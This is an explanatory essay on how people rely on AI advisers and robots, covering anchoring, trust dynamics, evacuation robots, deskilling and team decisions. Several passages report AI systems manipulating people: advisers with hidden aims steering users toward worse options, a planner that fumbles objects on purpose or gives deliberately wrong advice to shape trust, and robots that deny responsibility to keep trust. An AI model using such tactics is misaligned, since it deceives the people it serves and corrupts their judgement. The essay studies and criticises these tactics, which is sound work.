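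The farm trial's evidence for this kind of blindness is weaker. According to KIberblick's headline, experts follow the agent without noticing, but leaving the agent out of an explanation doesn't prove that someone was unaware of following it. People justifying a method to a board normally give the reasons for it, not who suggested it. An analyst who heard a good argument, agreed with it and repeated it might reasonably regard the choice as hers. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

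The difference may not matter much to anyone relying on the analysis. An analyst who was honestly persuaded had usually heard only one side, chosen by a coin flip. A manager also can't tell from her explanation how much of the judgement was independent, since it would probably sound just as convincing if she had heard the other side.

People's opinion of an adviser can be equally uninformative when the advice is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with software advisers. Two of the advisers had a hidden aim of steering people toward a worse option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. In financial decisions, they shifted preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 86.8% of people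 called one of them helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Unlike the farm trial, this experiment shows people moving toward options that were worse.

### Signing it off

The agent had much less direct influence on the analysts' final recommendation than on the steps before it. When a coin flip made the agent favour one policy, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend that policy, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The sample was small, so the result is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 35 points.

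The agent could still have affected the final decision by influencing which measure an analyst used, even if it had no further influence when the analyst wrote the recommendation. Suppose the advice service raises crop yields per hectare by 5% but also raises running costs per hectare by 3%. Yield per dollar then rises by only about 2%. The service passes the board's test of 3% to 4% if the analyst measures yield per hectare, but fails if the analyst measures yield per dollar.

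Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the four coin flips for the analytical choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The analysis was exploratory and used one invented data set, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although that could hardly explain a 72-point effect on the analytical choices.

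The data scientist Turner (2026) warns in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered. A reviewer might not notice these, because the code and arithmetic can be correct and an expert's signature suggests that somebody weighed the alternatives.

Working with the agent may still have been much better than working without it. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. If most of the difference in serious flaws is real, a manager should accept considerable one-sided influence over defensible choices to avoid so many outright mistakes.

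But the comparison with analyses done without AI was not randomised. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and the coin flips determined only which side it took. The analyses without AI came from outside that design, so the people who did them may have differed in skill, effort or circumstances. Such differences could account for part of the 49-point gap, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

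Assigning the agent's side at random made its influence visible, because different analysts received different advice. In ordinary use, sides are not assigned this way, and KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the same agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ten organisations that used it might therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as strong evidence, when most of that agreement came from using the same agent.

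### Why the rates differ

The analysts sided with the agent on 86% of their choices, and access to wrong advice reduced the film participants' right answers by about two-thirds. Among the pathologists, harmful reversals made up only 7% of assessments. Much of the gap arises because these figures measure different things.

The 86% includes all the choices on which analysts would have agreed with the agent anyway. The 7% is low partly because its denominator includes assessments in which the program was right and could not have misled anyone. The program was very accurate on about half of the 20 images. Even if it was on the wrong side of the 25% line for the other ten, it gave the 28 experts wrong advice only 280 times, and the 38 harmful reversals would be 14% of those cases. If it was wrong on four images, they would be 34% of 112 cases.

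The film figure comes from questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so nearly every consultation could do damage. It is also a net loss across two groups, not a count of people who changed their minds.

The tasks probably explain most of the remaining difference. The pathologists were doing familiar work and could compare the AI's number with the cells in the image. The film participants had only their memory. The analysts had data, but they could not use it to determine which of two defensible options was right, so they had no clear error to find in a proposal for either one.

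## How reliance changes with experience, errors and lost practice

The drone operators never learned whether their decisions were right, and the farm analysts worked with their agent for only about an hour. A team that uses the same robot for months sees some of the robot's proposals succeed and others fail, and each result can change how readily the team follows the next proposal.

### Trust as a running score

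A simple way to describe this learning is to treat trust as a running estimate of how often the robot succeeds. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep two totals for each person, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Every success adds a fixed amount to α, and every failure adds a fixed amount to β. The amounts vary from person to person, but for most people a failure adds more than a success. The model is called the Beta model because α and β are the parameters of a Beta distribution.

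Suppose a planner starts with α = 3 and β = 2, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 3 to β.

| Robot's record so far | Trust | Trust after one failure | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 10 successes | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.144 |
| 100 successes | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.027 |

A failure on the first day lowers trust in the robot about eight times as much as the same failure after 100 successes. With enough experience, this planner's trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or 0.75. If she used that figure as an estimate of the robot's accuracy, she would rely on the robot too little.

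Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats and were right 70% to 90% of the time. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 rounds. Given the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models. It fit most participants well, but four reported almost no trust throughout, and a few others' ratings swung in ways the drones' record did not explain. The model also predicts only the trust people report, which is loosely related to how they act.

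### Why rare failures teach too little

Only failures that a person notices can lower her trust. If the robot is wrong 10% of the time and the planner catches half of its errors, the robot seems to her to be right 95% of the time. Her trust then settles at 0.86, instead of the 0.75 it would reach if she caught every error.

When a robot is good, even someone who catches every error sees very few. A robot that is wrong once in 100 proposals has an 82% chance of getting 20 in a row right, and one that is wrong once in 20 has a 36% chance, so a run of 20 correct proposals is weak evidence of which robot a team has. The team would need about 300 proposals without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

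People often check a robot less as it keeps working well. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot, which they saw only on video, during a four-week safari trip. Each day they chose between an exciting safari, out of reach of a phone, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner was on safari then. By that point, trust had risen quickly and checks had become rarer. A demonstration of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect.

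Checking less after a good run is sensible, since each check meant the participants gave up a day's safari. Stopping altogether is riskier, because a person who never checks can't find out that the robot has changed. A check every third day would have fallen on one of the bad days.

### Following a robot in a staged fire

Seeing a robot fail should make people more careful. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this with a physical robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them it navigated badly, which according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) meant going into the wrong room and driving in circles before reaching the right one.

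While the participants were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the brightly lit robot was standing in the smoke, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although the doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

Only 13 of them had seen it navigate badly. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, about 5% of groups that size would still have no one who refused. But the result does rule out the idea that most people would abandon the robot after seeing it get lost.

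The researchers tried other failures with 16 more people. For several, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. For six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of them squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. These groups are too small to give meaningful percentages, but they suggest that an obvious mistake during the emergency matters more than one made beforehand.

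Following the robot in the main experiment was more reasonable than it sounds. The back exit was real, and as far as the participants knew, the fire could have been near the entrance. The robot's trouble finding a meeting room was also weak evidence that it didn't know where the fire exits were. Following a robot that an experimenter has just described as broken, or waiting beside it in the smoke, is harder to defend.

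### One mistake on a screen

The same group got a very different result in virtual evacuations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) told 129 people online that they had 60 seconds to leave a building, and offered them a simulated robot as a guide. About 70% accepted. When the robot led them straight to the exit, 29 out of 30 chose it again in a second building. When it wandered or stopped short of the exit, only about half did, and the share who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points.

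In another version, 106 people tried to earn a one-dollar bonus that shrank the longer they took. Trust fell just as far after a failure, but 42 of the 60 people whose robot had failed used it again, compared with 25 of the 30 whose robot had done well. Some who went back to a failed robot were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than none or expected it to improve. Six hadn't realised the robot had done badly. In a pilot, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

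### Apologies, promises and denials

A robot can also try to regain people's trust. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) analysed results from 319 people in another virtual office. A simulated robot led them to a meeting room, then an alarm sounded and they had 30 seconds to leave. Of those the robot had guided efficiently, 71% followed it to an exit, compared with 24% of those it had led by a roundabout route.

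The robot showed some people a message apologising for the roundabout trip or promising to do better. Showing the message on arrival at the meeting room did not significantly increase the number who followed the robot later. But the rate returned to about that of the efficient robot when the message appeared during the emergency, as the robot was asking people to follow it again.

Significantly more people followed the robot after a late promise than after an early one, which is good evidence that timing matters for promises. The difference between early and late apologies was not significant (p = 0.089), so an early apology may help somewhat. The analysis left out people who couldn't remember the robot's message, and the message would probably have affected them less.

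It is troubling that the robot could repair people's reliance just by displaying a message, without giving them any better reason to rely on it. It had not become a better guide, and a promise is easy to display. A third message, "This exit is closer", also worked. The exit was about as far away as the marked one, but nobody tried to check the claim.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how people move between high and low trust in a robot that delivers medicine. After a failed delivery, people with high trust kept it with a probability of 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility and 0.83 if it gave a detailed explanation. When trust was already low, a denial never restored it, an explanation restored it with a probability of 0.10, and a successful delivery did so with a probability of 0.21. At that rate, regaining a sceptic's trust takes about five successful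 deliveries on average. A company that wanted to keep trusting customers might therefore prefer denials, even though they would not help customers learn how reliable the robot is.

### Why the fire and the screen disagree

Nobody has tested the differences between the staged fire and the virtual ones separately, so any explanation is partly a guess. The obvious one is that the staged fire was more realistic. Smoke and an alarm may leave people less able to recall what the robot did earlier, and Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. Time pressure alone can't explain the conflicting results, because the virtual evacuees had a countdown on the screen.

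The experimenters' presence may also have mattered. Volunteers in a university building probably assume that nobody will let them come to harm, and a robot pointing its arms at an exit seems much like another instruction from the experimenters. Someone at home, with no researcher nearby, has less reason to follow a robot's directions.

A lack of alternatives is a weaker explanation. People in the staged fire knew at least one way out, since they had just walked in through it. In the repair study, 126 of the 149 people who ignored the robot used an alternative they could see, the nearby marked exit. But people faced a different kind of choice in the maze experiments, where they decided whether to have a guide before the round began, whereas in the staged fire the robot was already there and pointing, and refusing meant walking away from it.

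The staged fire, despite its small sample, is better evidence of what people will do in the first few seconds of a real emergency. The virtual experiments are more useful for predicting calmer decisions, such as whether a planning team will use the robot's schedule again the next day.

### Complacency and planted failures

*Complacency* means checking a machine less than its reliability and the stakes justify. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured it directly by recording what information 24 people looked at while running a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants generally looked at too little of the information needed to verify each diagnosis.

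During training, the software had given half of the participants some wrong diagnoses, while the researchers had only warned the others that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced the failures later checked the software's diagnoses more than those who had only been warned, but still not enough. Bahner and colleagues concluded that such training reduces complacency but may not be sufficient.

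The Beta model suggests one reason. If the planner who starts at 0.600 sees one planted failure during training, her trust after 20 successes in real work is 0.821, compared with 0.920 without the planted failure. After 100 successes, the gap has shrunk from about 10 points to less than 3. The model leaves out what she may have learned about how a wrong diagnosis looks, which could last longer. Even so, a company that plants failures only in the first week should expect their effect to fade. Planting too many would make people start to reject good proposals.

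### Losing the ability to work alone

People need skill to recognise a bad proposal, and they may lose that skill if a machine does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (not the Bainbridge of the 2011 robot experiment) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a supervisor who used to be an expert may be out of practice when she has to step in. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong, and she may have lost track of what is happening while a robot did the scheduling. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the fewest chances to practise.

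The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on some days.

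In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer if it isn't removed, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But this was an observational study that compared two periods, and more than the software changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. In 37% of cases, the records didn't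 include the reason for the colonoscopy.

The result is hard to interpret because when the doctors did use the software in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly so. If the patients were comparable, software that helps doctors find adenomas should have raised the rate above 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if unaided performance did fall, trials comparing the same doctors with and without AI could exaggerate the software's benefit.

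It also seems unlikely that doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience would lose much skill in three months. A loss of attention or motivation, which Budzyń and colleagues suggest, is more plausible. If so, regular work without the software did not prevent it, because these doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

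| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better with the software. No other change from the first phase was significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The results from the two countries may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software, as one would expect if inattention is the cause.

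The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance that experienced doctors keep their skills. Its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

Other evidence is mostly encouraging but has weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using AI, which an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a reassuring signal. But doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked early training with AI to better colonoscopies later, but studied only six doctors.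 A broader review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Bainbridge's argument is still a good reason to measure how well people work without the machine, but the colonoscopy data don't yet show that AI has made doctors less skilled.

### Robots that plan around a person's trust

Engineers can also use *trust-aware planning*, in which a program estimates how much its user trusts the robot and chooses its actions accordingly. In Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues' *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a person and a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object. The team scored points for each result.

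| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it will succeed more than 75% of the time. A bottle carries no such risk, so even someone who distrusts the robot can let it try.

The program can't observe trust directly, so it assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and updates these using the robot's results and whether the person steps in. It relies on estimates, from 222 earlier participants, of how successes and failures change trust and how trust affects whether people step in. The program then searches for the order of actions with the highest expected total score, accounting for how each action affects what the person will do later.

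The trust-aware program moved the bottles first and the glass last. A program that ignored trust moved the glass first because it was worth the most. In an online experiment with 201 people watching videos, the trust-aware order reduced interventions on the glass by 31%. In an experiment with 20 people and the physical arm, it reduced them by 71%. The teams' scores were significantly better in both experiments. But the robot never failed in either one, so people were always better off relying on it than stepping in.

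Chen and colleagues also calculated what the program would do if the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would then lose 7.8 points on average. When they allowed deliberate failures, the program had the robot reach for the can first to find out how trusting the person was. If the person didn't step in, the robot fumbled the bottles on purpose, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. In simulations, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust, but they didn't test it with real people.

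This solution is clever, but it steers people by misleading them. The arm couldn't speak, but a robot that can should instead warn people that it often drops glasses. Moving the bottles first is easier to defend because new employees also start with easy jobs and the successes people see are real, although success with a plastic bottle is weak evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass.

A robot's advice can depend heavily on what its program assumes about people. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that advises someone whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. If the program assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, it sometimes gave the wrong recommendation on purpose so that the person would make the right choice. Guo and colleagues reduced these deliberate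 errors by rewarding the program for gaining trust, especially early in the mission.

In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that distrustful people fall back on their own judgement. They say this assumption removes the program's incentive to manipulate the person, as long as both have the same goal. In their experiment, software advised 12 engineering students during a simulated search in which they had to weigh time against a soldier's safety. Students trusted the software most, and agreed with it most often, when it learned how they weighed the two and advised them accordingly. Adapting in this way is a legitimate means of gaining trust when the disagreement is about priorities, but adapting to a student's mistaken beliefs about where the threats were would be flattery.

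*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes another planner, which calibrates what the person and the robot each believe about the other's intentions and abilities. The paper reports better team performance and higher trust. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), some recent methods make robots deliberately unpredictable to force people to comply, which erodes trust over repeated encounters. The paper's own method aims to preserve trust while keeping the influence that the robot needs. Whether that is acceptable depends on who decides what the robot needs, because rewarding a program whenever someone accepts its proposal also rewards it for building trust that the proposals don't deserve.

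Deliberate failures can also mislead people about what a robot can do. Someone at work who watched a robot drop three bottles, without knowing that it did so on purpose, would reasonably conclude that it can't handle bottles and might carry them herself from then on. An instructor who plants errors in a training session can prevent this by explaining them afterwards.

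## How a team handles a robot's proposal

Most experiments on trust and anchoring pair one person with one machine. At work, a robot's proposed schedule often goes to several people, and each may know something the others don't. A fitter may know that the robot's gripper can't reach a cable, while the shift manager knows that a delivery will block the floor at noon. Together they can catch mistakes that either would miss alone.

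Suppose a schedule contains a mistake, and each of three people has a 40% chance of noticing it. If they check separately, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them notices. But people in a group may check less carefully because they expect the others to check. If that cuts each person's chance to 15%, the chance that anyone notices falls to 39%, slightly below the 40% chance for one person who knows nobody else is checking. Even then, the mistake gets fixed only if whoever notices it speaks up and the others listen.

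Psychologists call this drop in effort *social loafing*. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task rather like monitoring a reliable machine for failures.

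### Three people repeating one answer

A team can also lose the benefit of having several opinions if everyone consults the same machine. Suppose three supervisors each ask a robot whether a load is safe to lift, and each gives the site manager its answer as their own opinion. The robot is right 90% of the time. If the manager treats these as independent opinions, each 90% reliable, she will put the odds that they are right at 729 to 1 (0.9³ ÷ 0.1³). The real odds are 9 to 1, because all three answers came from the same robot.

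Most teams do some checking of their own. In the table, each supervisor would be right 70% of the time without the robot, and the supervisors' errors are independent of the robot's and of each other's.

| What each supervisor does | Share of the robot's wrong answers that all three approve | How often the robot is right when all three approve |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every load independently | 3% | 99% |
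| Repeats the robot's answer on 80% of loads and judges the rest | 64% | 92% |
| Always repeats the robot's answer | 100% | 90% |

In the middle row, three approvals give the manager hardly any information beyond the robot's answer. They could still make her much more confident, because she can't see how much checking went into them.

Even three independent supervisors should not overrule this robot by majority vote, because their majority would be right only 78% of the time, compared with 90% for the robot. They should overrule it only if all three disagree with it, which raises accuracy to 91%. Their independent judgments are more useful for deciding which loads to inspect. The robot is right 99% of the time when all three agree with it and 86% of the time otherwise, so the team can limit inspections to loads where at least one supervisor disagrees.

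Asking the same software again doesn't provide a second opinion, because it may give the same answer, as the farm analysts' agent usually did in test runs. A different machine helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

### A second person in the cockpit

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues tested whether a second person also protects a crew against automation bias. According to the NASA report, 144 students did a computer task that imitated flying, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. A software aid announced events and recommended which button to press. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

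The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

If one person misses about 31% of unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large. The second student therefore added much less than an independent check would have. One reason may be that the second student also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties.

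Reminders didn't help much. Showing students the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no significant effect, and telling them that they must verify instructions didn't significantly reduce errors. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them worked better. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had the usual training. They were no better at noticing unannounced events, perhaps because these events, unlike wrong instructions, gave them nothing to check.

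The crews may still have done better with the aid than they would have without it. In a related experiment, 80 students did the task alone. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, but they responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with 84.

Unlike students, airline pilots train to work together as a crew. This training, called *crew resource management*, began after several accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that it teaches pilots to seek their teammates' opinions and use each person's abilities. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel simulation with professional pilots. According to Skitka, automation bias was still a problem, so professional training does not remove it. But all the pilots worked in pairs, so the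 simulation can't show whether having a second pilot helped.

### Conforming to robots

People in a group may also go along with an answer they believe is wrong. In 1951 Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants followed the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was easy to see. This is mainly *normative conformity*, agreeing in order to fit in. *Informational conformity* is treating other people's answers as evidence. Deference to an expert robot is usually informational, but in a team both kinds can happen at once.

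*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated Asch's experiment with small physical robots. Sixty adults answered alone, with three other people or with three Nao robots. Gizmodo reports that the other people or the robots all gave the same wrong answer in two of every three tests. Adults often followed the people but resisted the robots. Children aged 7 to 9 did conform to the robots.

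Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, suggested in Digital Trends' *Robots can peer pressure kids* that children of that age see a robot as a social character instead of electronics and plastic. He also acknowledged that the task was so simple that the answer was not in doubt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adults feel little need to please a group of robots, but weak evidence of what they do when they are unsure. In the drone experiment, where people doubted their own answers, a single robot often changed their minds.

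In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) found that adults do conform to robots, although earlier robot versions of Asch's test had failed to make them do so. They draw on a theory that people consider truth, trust and social solidarity when deciding whether to conform. An adult who can see the right answer and has no loyalty to three robots has little reason to agree with them. When the right answer isn't visible, trust in the robots can matter more.

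*Adults still can't resist* (2022) criticises Vollmer and colleagues for testing one person among several robots, when a robot is more likely to be in the minority among people. It reports that a single social robot can induce normative conformity in adults. The single-robot case is closer to a planning team, where a robot may first convince one member, who then backs its plan. Anyone who still objects has to disagree with a colleague as well as a machine, and adults also conform to other people. An early objection could have the opposite effect. In Asch's later experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity.

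### Expert power and the cadet study

*Expert power*, the influence that comes from seeming knowledgeable, is one of five kinds of power that John French and Bertram Raven distinguished in 1959. *Legitimate power* is the formal authority that comes with a role. *Reward power* and *coercive power* come from being able to hand out benefits or penalties, and *referent power* comes from being someone others admire or identify with. A robot can have several of these. If a company orders its staff to follow a robot's schedule, for example, the robot has legitimate power even if everyone thinks the schedule is poor.

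Expert power can also change how a team treats its own members. If a manager introduces a robot as the expert, a junior fitter who knows about the cable may assume that the robot has already accounted for it and say nothing.

*Expert Power Dynamics in Human–Robot Team Decision-Making* (2026), the abstract of a talk from 7 May 2026, describes a study of this kind of influence. Two cadets imagine they are stranded in a desert and rank a list of items by how much each would help them survive. They rank the items alone first, then discuss them and agree on a joint ranking. During the discussion, an expert adviser recommends where to rank items and explains why. The adviser is a human or a robot, and the cadets meet it in person or in virtual reality.

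The researchers compare the rankings with an established one by survival experts. The usual score for such a task is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in the experts' list. Suppose the experts' order is mirror, coat, water, torch, map, and a pair chooses water, mirror, map, coat, torch. The mirror and torch are each one place off and the other three items are each two places off, so the score is 8. A perfect ranking scores 0, and the exact reverse scores 12.

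Because the cadets first rank the items alone, the researchers can see what the discussion added. If the cadets scored 10 and 6 alone and 8 together, their team score is only the average of the two, and they would have done better to adopt the second cadet's list. But a low team score doesn't necessarily show good judgement, since two cadets who copy the adviser without thinking will score 0 if it recommends the experts' own ranking. The researchers can tell sensible reliance from blind deference only if the adviser is wrong about some items, and the abstract doesn't mention whether it is.

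During the in-person sessions, a *confederate*, someone who secretly works with the researchers, operates the humanoid robot from a script. This *Wizard of Oz* method lets a human and a robot give the same advice, so any difference in influence is more likely to come from who seems to be giving it. The disadvantage is that a robot with a hidden operator may respond more smoothly than an autonomous robot would. The study can show how cadets treat a robot that seems capable, but not how well such a robot would advise them.

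The cadets also answer questions about team cohesion and responsibility for the decision, and the researchers log their behaviour. These measures could show whether a pair blames the robot for a ranking they both approved. The abstract includes no results, so the study does not yet show whether a robot expert influences a team as much as a human one.

### Letting the robot divide the work

People in these experiments could turn down the advice, but a factory manager might let the robot assign the work. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested three ways of dividing the authority to assign work in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015). Each of 24 participants worked with a physical PR2 robot and a human assistant to collect kits of Lego parts and build a model. The robot could only fetch kits, while the people could also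 build.

In one session the participant assigned every task. In another, participants chose their own tasks and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In a third, the robot assigned everything. The robot always decided the order of the work, using the scheduler Tercio. Each participant tried all three arrangements, and the researchers varied the order of the sessions to balance out the effects of practice.

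| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |
| Shared | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |

Teams were fastest when the robot assigned everything. Faster planning accounted for 285 seconds of the 347-second difference between the top and bottom rows. The planning saving might be smaller at work, because each participant assigned the whole team's tasks only once, by hand, and would probably get quicker with practice. Assembly was also about 11% faster with the robot's plan.

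One reason may be that people used the team less well. When they had a say, they gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. They also tended to have the robot fetch kits for them instead of for the assistant. This suits someone who wants to stay busy building, but it isn't necessarily the quickest way to finish the model.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves, although the researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. Participants hadn't seen their times, so they were judging from experience. One said planning for three workers was a headache and the robot did it much better. Another said there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override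 it.

This seems to conflict with Saunderson and Nejat's finding that Pepper was less persuasive when it was in charge. But Pepper ran a session in which people had to answer questions, while the PR2 took over a chore many participants were glad to give up. People may accept a robot's authority more readily when it saves them work than when it supervises them.

Gombolay and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a human in the robot's role, who pretended to write the schedule while Tercio produced it out of sight. Participants felt that the human understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. But giving the robot more authority improved people's opinion of it more than giving the human the same authority did. This may be because people expect a human to be good at scheduling and are more impressed when a robot is.

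The experiment is good evidence that a robot can save a team time when it has an accurate description of the job. It doesn't test whether people can catch a bad plan, because the researchers had measured how long each participant took and entered all the rules.

### Losing track of the team

When a plan fails, people need to know what their teammates are doing so that they can reorganise the work. This is part of *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) measured it with the same kind of robot and Lego task. Each of the 20 participants worked under only one of the three arrangements and had three minutes to study the finished schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, the researchers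 stopped the team and unexpectedly asked what each member was doing and had already done.

They counted every task that a participant wrongly named or left out, so a lower score is better.

| Who assigned the tasks | Errors about current actions | Errors about all past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |
| Shared | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |

Awareness was worst when the robot decided everything, but it did not fall steadily as the robot decided more. People who shared the decision made the fewest errors about current actions, though not significantly fewer than people who assigned everything. For past actions, the only significant difference was between people who assigned everything and people who assigned nothing. Each group had around seven people, so the exact averages could easily change in a larger study.

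Making a plan may help people remember it. But the participants who assigned the tasks had also spent more time with the plan before the three-minute review began, and a longer review might have helped the others catch up. The experiment ended with the questions, so it doesn't show how much worse the less aware participants would have been at taking over.

Poorer awareness may be acceptable if the robot rarely fails. Letting the robot assign everything saved about two minutes per job compared with sharing the decision. If a team that has lost track of the work loses an extra ten minutes when the robot breaks down, this approach would still save time overall unless the robot broke down in more than about one job in five. But saving two minutes would be a poor reason to accept confusion that could injure someone.

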